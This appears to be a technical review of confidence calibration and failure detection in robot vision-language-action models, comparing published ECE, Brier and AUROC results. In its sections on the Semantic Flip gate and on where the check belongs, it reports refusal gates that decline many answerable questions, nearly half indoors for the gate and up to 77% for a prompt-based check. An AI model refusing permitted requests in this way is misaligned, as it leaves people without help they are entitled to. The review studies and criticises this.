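Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four models that output movements as tokens. One of them, OpenVLA, produces seven tokens per step, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. The confidence score is the average probability of the chosen tokens, a measure also often used for written answers. It describes only the next movement, but the researchers use it to predict whether the whole task will succeed. They reason that a model in a familiar situation tends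 both to choose its movements with high probability and to succeed.

A model can be uncertain about its next action even when the task is sure to succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm moving with nothing in its grip, when it makes no difference whether the gripper is open. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random, the model will be uncertain about which to do.

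Zollo and Zemel ran their tests in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, with 500 trials for each model and group of tasks. The table shows the success rate, followed by the ECE of the confidence before the first movement.

| Tasks | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 88.0% / 0.060 | 93.6% / 0.046 | 96.2% / 0.082 | 96.0% / 0.210 |
| Different layouts | 82.8% / 0.088 | 86.0% / 0.113 | 97.2% / 0.162 | 89.4% / 0.099 |
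| Different goals | 75.8% / 0.151 | 84.6% / 0.129 | 95.8% / 0.116 | 88.0% / 0.065 |
| Longer tasks | 53.2% / 0.381 | 77.2% / 0.175 | 93.2% / 0.134 | 67.4% / 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration got worse as the tasks got harder. OpenVLA failed almost half of the longer tasks. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on those tasks was about 91%.

UniVLA and NORA do not follow this pattern, and some of their calibration error is underconfidence. NORA succeeded in 96% of the object trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 4 of its 21 points of ECE on those trials. Both models compress movements into codes, which may weaken the connection between token probabilities and success.

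### When to stop

Zollo and Zemel also tracked OpenVLA's confidence through each trial. Calibration improved sharply until about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be largest around halfway.

The late decline occurs because the model can still give the robot's next movement a high probability when the robot may have no chance of completing its task, for example after it has knocked a bottle over.

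In one trial, a robot was told to put a wine bottle on a rack. Its confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before it touched the bottle, and it later knocked the bottle down. In another trial, confidence started below the researchers' proposed threshold for stopping but then rose, and the robot succeeded. The researchers therefore suggest stopping only if confidence is low and the gripper is close to an object. They illustrated this rule with a few trials but did not test it as a working system. The rule failed in some of those trials, for example by flagging a grasp that turned out well.

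The halfway point of an attempt is easy to find in a recording, but not during the task, when the attempt's total length is still unknown. The robot would need a separate estimate of its progress.

### Averaging over rewordings

The first of Zollo and Zemel's two fixes averages the robot model's confidence over different wordings of the instruction. A language model writes 20 versions, such as "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl", and the robot model produces a confidence score for each. The robot still follows the original instruction.

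The next table compares ECE before and after averaging. The last column gives the Brier score, calculated from the published success rates, of a system whose confidence always equals the model's success rate on that group of tasks.

| Model and tasks | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score, always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layouts | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
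| OpenVLA, objects | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, goals | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, layouts | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, layouts | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| MolmoAct, layouts | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

Averaging lowered OpenVLA's ECE by 24% to 40% but did little for the other three models. The Brier scores suggest that even OpenVLA's improved confidence was of little use for predicting which trials would fail, since giving every trial the same confidence would have scored about as well or better. But a developer needs trials with recorded outcomes to choose that constant value, which averaging does not require.

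A retest of the method on a later version of OpenVLA supports the same conclusion. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging over rewordings with a new method that checks whether the model's internal states resemble those from successful demonstrations at the same stage of a task. Averaging had the lower ECE during the task, 0.028 against 0.119, but the worse Brier score, 0.165 against 0.107. Always stating the success rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.167. Averaging also took 11 times as long, at 713 milliseconds per score.

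The comparison may make VLAConf look better than it is, because VLAConf uses the number of elapsed steps. The researchers measured confidence halfway through each trial and counted a successful trial as ending at the moment of success. Failed trials presumably ran to the time limit, so their halfway point came later.

### Rescaling each action dimension

The second fix extends Platt scaling, which normally applies one curve to the final score. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each action dimension and average the results:

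c′ = (1/7) × Σ_d σ(α_d × m_d + β_d)

Here m_d is the probability of the chosen token in dimension d, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in ordinary Platt scaling. Each dimension has its own curve because some movements are much more common in the training data than others. For example, a gripper command appears in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare.

Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, fitting a separate curve to each dimension can change which trials rank as most likely to succeed. Suppose there are two dimensions, and one trial has probabilities of 0.9 for the gripper and 0.5 for the wrist, while another has the reverse. Their averages are equal, but if only the wrist's probability is related to success, the separate curves will give the second trial a higher score.

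The researchers tried this on OpenVLA and MolmoAct, fitting the curves on 100 trials and testing on the other 400. ECE differed between dimensions by up to a factor of two, and separate curves consistently did better than a single one, lowering ECE by almost 20% in some cases. The paper charts these results but does not list the ECE values before and after.

Zollo and Zemel ran all their tests in simulation, using models fine-tuned on the same groups of tasks. The wordings and starting positions varied, but the researchers did not test unfamiliar objects.

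### Judging the whole run

A score based on one step misses how the attempt has been going. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) describe a method that uses every step. They designed it for language-model agents, which reason and call software tools, and did not test it on robots. The method calculates 48 signals from the token probabilities of everything the agent wrote. These signals cover how confidence changes from step to step, how unstable it is within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. The researchers combine them with a weighted formula like the one Dang and colleagues used, fitted to runs with known outcomes.

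An agent that chose the wrong tool early may be very confident in its last step, but its uncertainty about the tool remains in the record and can lower the final score.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply a related idea to robot models. Their method trains the forecast at each step towards the forecast at the next one, so information about the final result passes back to earlier steps. They report that this makes token probabilities competitive with methods that use a model's internal states.

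Without such training, the probabilities can be useless for predicting failure. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested OpenVLA on the longer LIBERO tasks and found that its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.449, no better than chance. Godwin then trained the model to assign higher probabilities to its movements in successful runs than in failed ones, which raised the AUROC to 0.739. The training also changed the movements, and the success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55%. A simple probe of the original model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.644 without changing its movements. The test was too small to show that the retrained model predicted failure better than the probe.

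A failure detector with a good AUROC may still not give a usable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Disagreement among the model's proposed movements did not predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.496. A probe identified the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, but it was tested on the same tasks and starting positions used to fit it. When the image was shifted instead, the probe's AUROC was 0.689. Even with a clear view, the probe raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run, though some may have been correct because OpenVLA often fails in that condition too.

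### Requests about things that are not there

A robot can also fail because the request has no valid answer. Some guide robots store images from their route and reply to a question with a location on the map. If someone asks for a printer in a building without one, these systems still output a location, and the robot may lead the person there. *Semantic Flip* (2026), released in June, trains a small network, or gate, to refuse such questions. It creates the training examples from ordinary answerable questions in two ways:

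1. **Change the question.** A language model rewrites it so that it refers to something ambiguous, assumes something false or asks for a matter of taste. The video stays the same.
2. **Change the video.** Software finds the object named in the question, locates it in each frame and paints it out. The question stays the same.

The gate computes a score from the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights do not change, and the robot refuses to answer if the score is above 0.5. The first test below uses questions about locations on a campus. Half of the questions are unanswerable, and the training and test videos come from different places. The second test uses questions about indoor scenes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unanswerable questions refused and the share of answerable questions accepted.

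| Test | Method | Balanced accuracy | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Best prompt-based check | 0.878 | 96.3% | 20.7% |
| Campus | Semantic Flip | 0.956 | 94.7% | 3.4% |
| Indoor | Best prompt-based check | 0.584 | 94.2% | 77.4% |
| Indoor | Semantic Flip | 0.668 | 81.6% | 47.9% |

The gate refuses far fewer answerable questions, but it also catches slightly fewer unanswerable ones on campus and clearly fewer indoors. Indoors, it still refuses almost half of the answerable questions.

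Whether the gate detects missing objects is less certain. On the campus test, training with rewritten questions alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.950, while training with edited videos alone gave 0.724. The gate may therefore have learned mostly to recognize the wording of unanswerable questions. About half of the unanswerable campus questions are about things no camera can show, such as the temperature of a lab, and a program could spot many of these without the video.

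The other 68 questions are about absent objects. The overall figures imply that the gate refused at least 89% of those, so it caught more than the easy kind. But a language model drafted all the unanswerable questions, while the answerable ones came from an older set, so differences in wording could have helped the gate tell them apart. Testing a classifier given only the question would settle this, but the paper does not report such a test for the campus questions.

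An absent object is also different from an unfamiliar one. The printer was a familiar object that was not in the building. The study does not show what the gate would do if the robot had passed a rare object and stored it under the wrong name.

### Where the check belongs

*Semantic Flip* also compares prompt-based checks at three points in the campus robot's search, first with text alone and then with retrieved video frames.

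| When the system can refuse | Balanced accuracy, text | Balanced accuracy, frames | Answerable questions refused, text | Answerable questions refused, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.778 | 0.730 | 44.4% | 54.1% |
| During the search, as one of the agent's tools | 0.878 | 0.789 | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| After the agent has chosen a location | 0.678 | 0.793 | 60.7% | 39.3% |

Frames improved only the last check. The paper's text says they also improved the first, but its figures show a drop. All six versions refused at least 96% of the unanswerable questions, so the differences come almost entirely from refusals of answerable questions.

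A likely reason is that a few frames are poor evidence that an object is absent. When the check happens before or during the search, the object may be in parts of the video that the agent has not yet retrieved, and a refusal ends the search. Once the agent has chosen a location, the check can compare that specific answer with the frames. The study did not test this explanation. The versions with frames also used a different model for the check, which could account for part of the change.

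### Cups of another colour

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) reports the real-robot test closest to one with an unfamiliar object. An arm trained to put a green cup in a box was given a black cup instead and succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts. The paper's method makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the proposed movements vary. This variation separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.862. A detector that measures how far the model's internal states are from those in successful green-cup runs did better, at 0.948.

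In simulation, the order was reversed. Across 12 sets of altered tasks, the weight changes averaged 0.866 and the novelty detector 0.736. A strange-looking scene does not always lead to failure, so novelty alone can be a poor warning. The altered objects in these tasks were still the same kinds of object and differed only in features such as colour, texture or size.

Huang and colleagues also tested changed objects in simulation, but first refitted the confidence scores on labelled trials from each altered set. Averaging over rewordings then had an almost perfect ECE of 0.003, but its Brier score of 0.2245 was practically the same as for always stating the 65.9% success rate. VLAConf's Brier score was 0.050, again measured at the halfway point. A robot that meets a new object in someone's kitchen would have no labelled trials with it to refit on.
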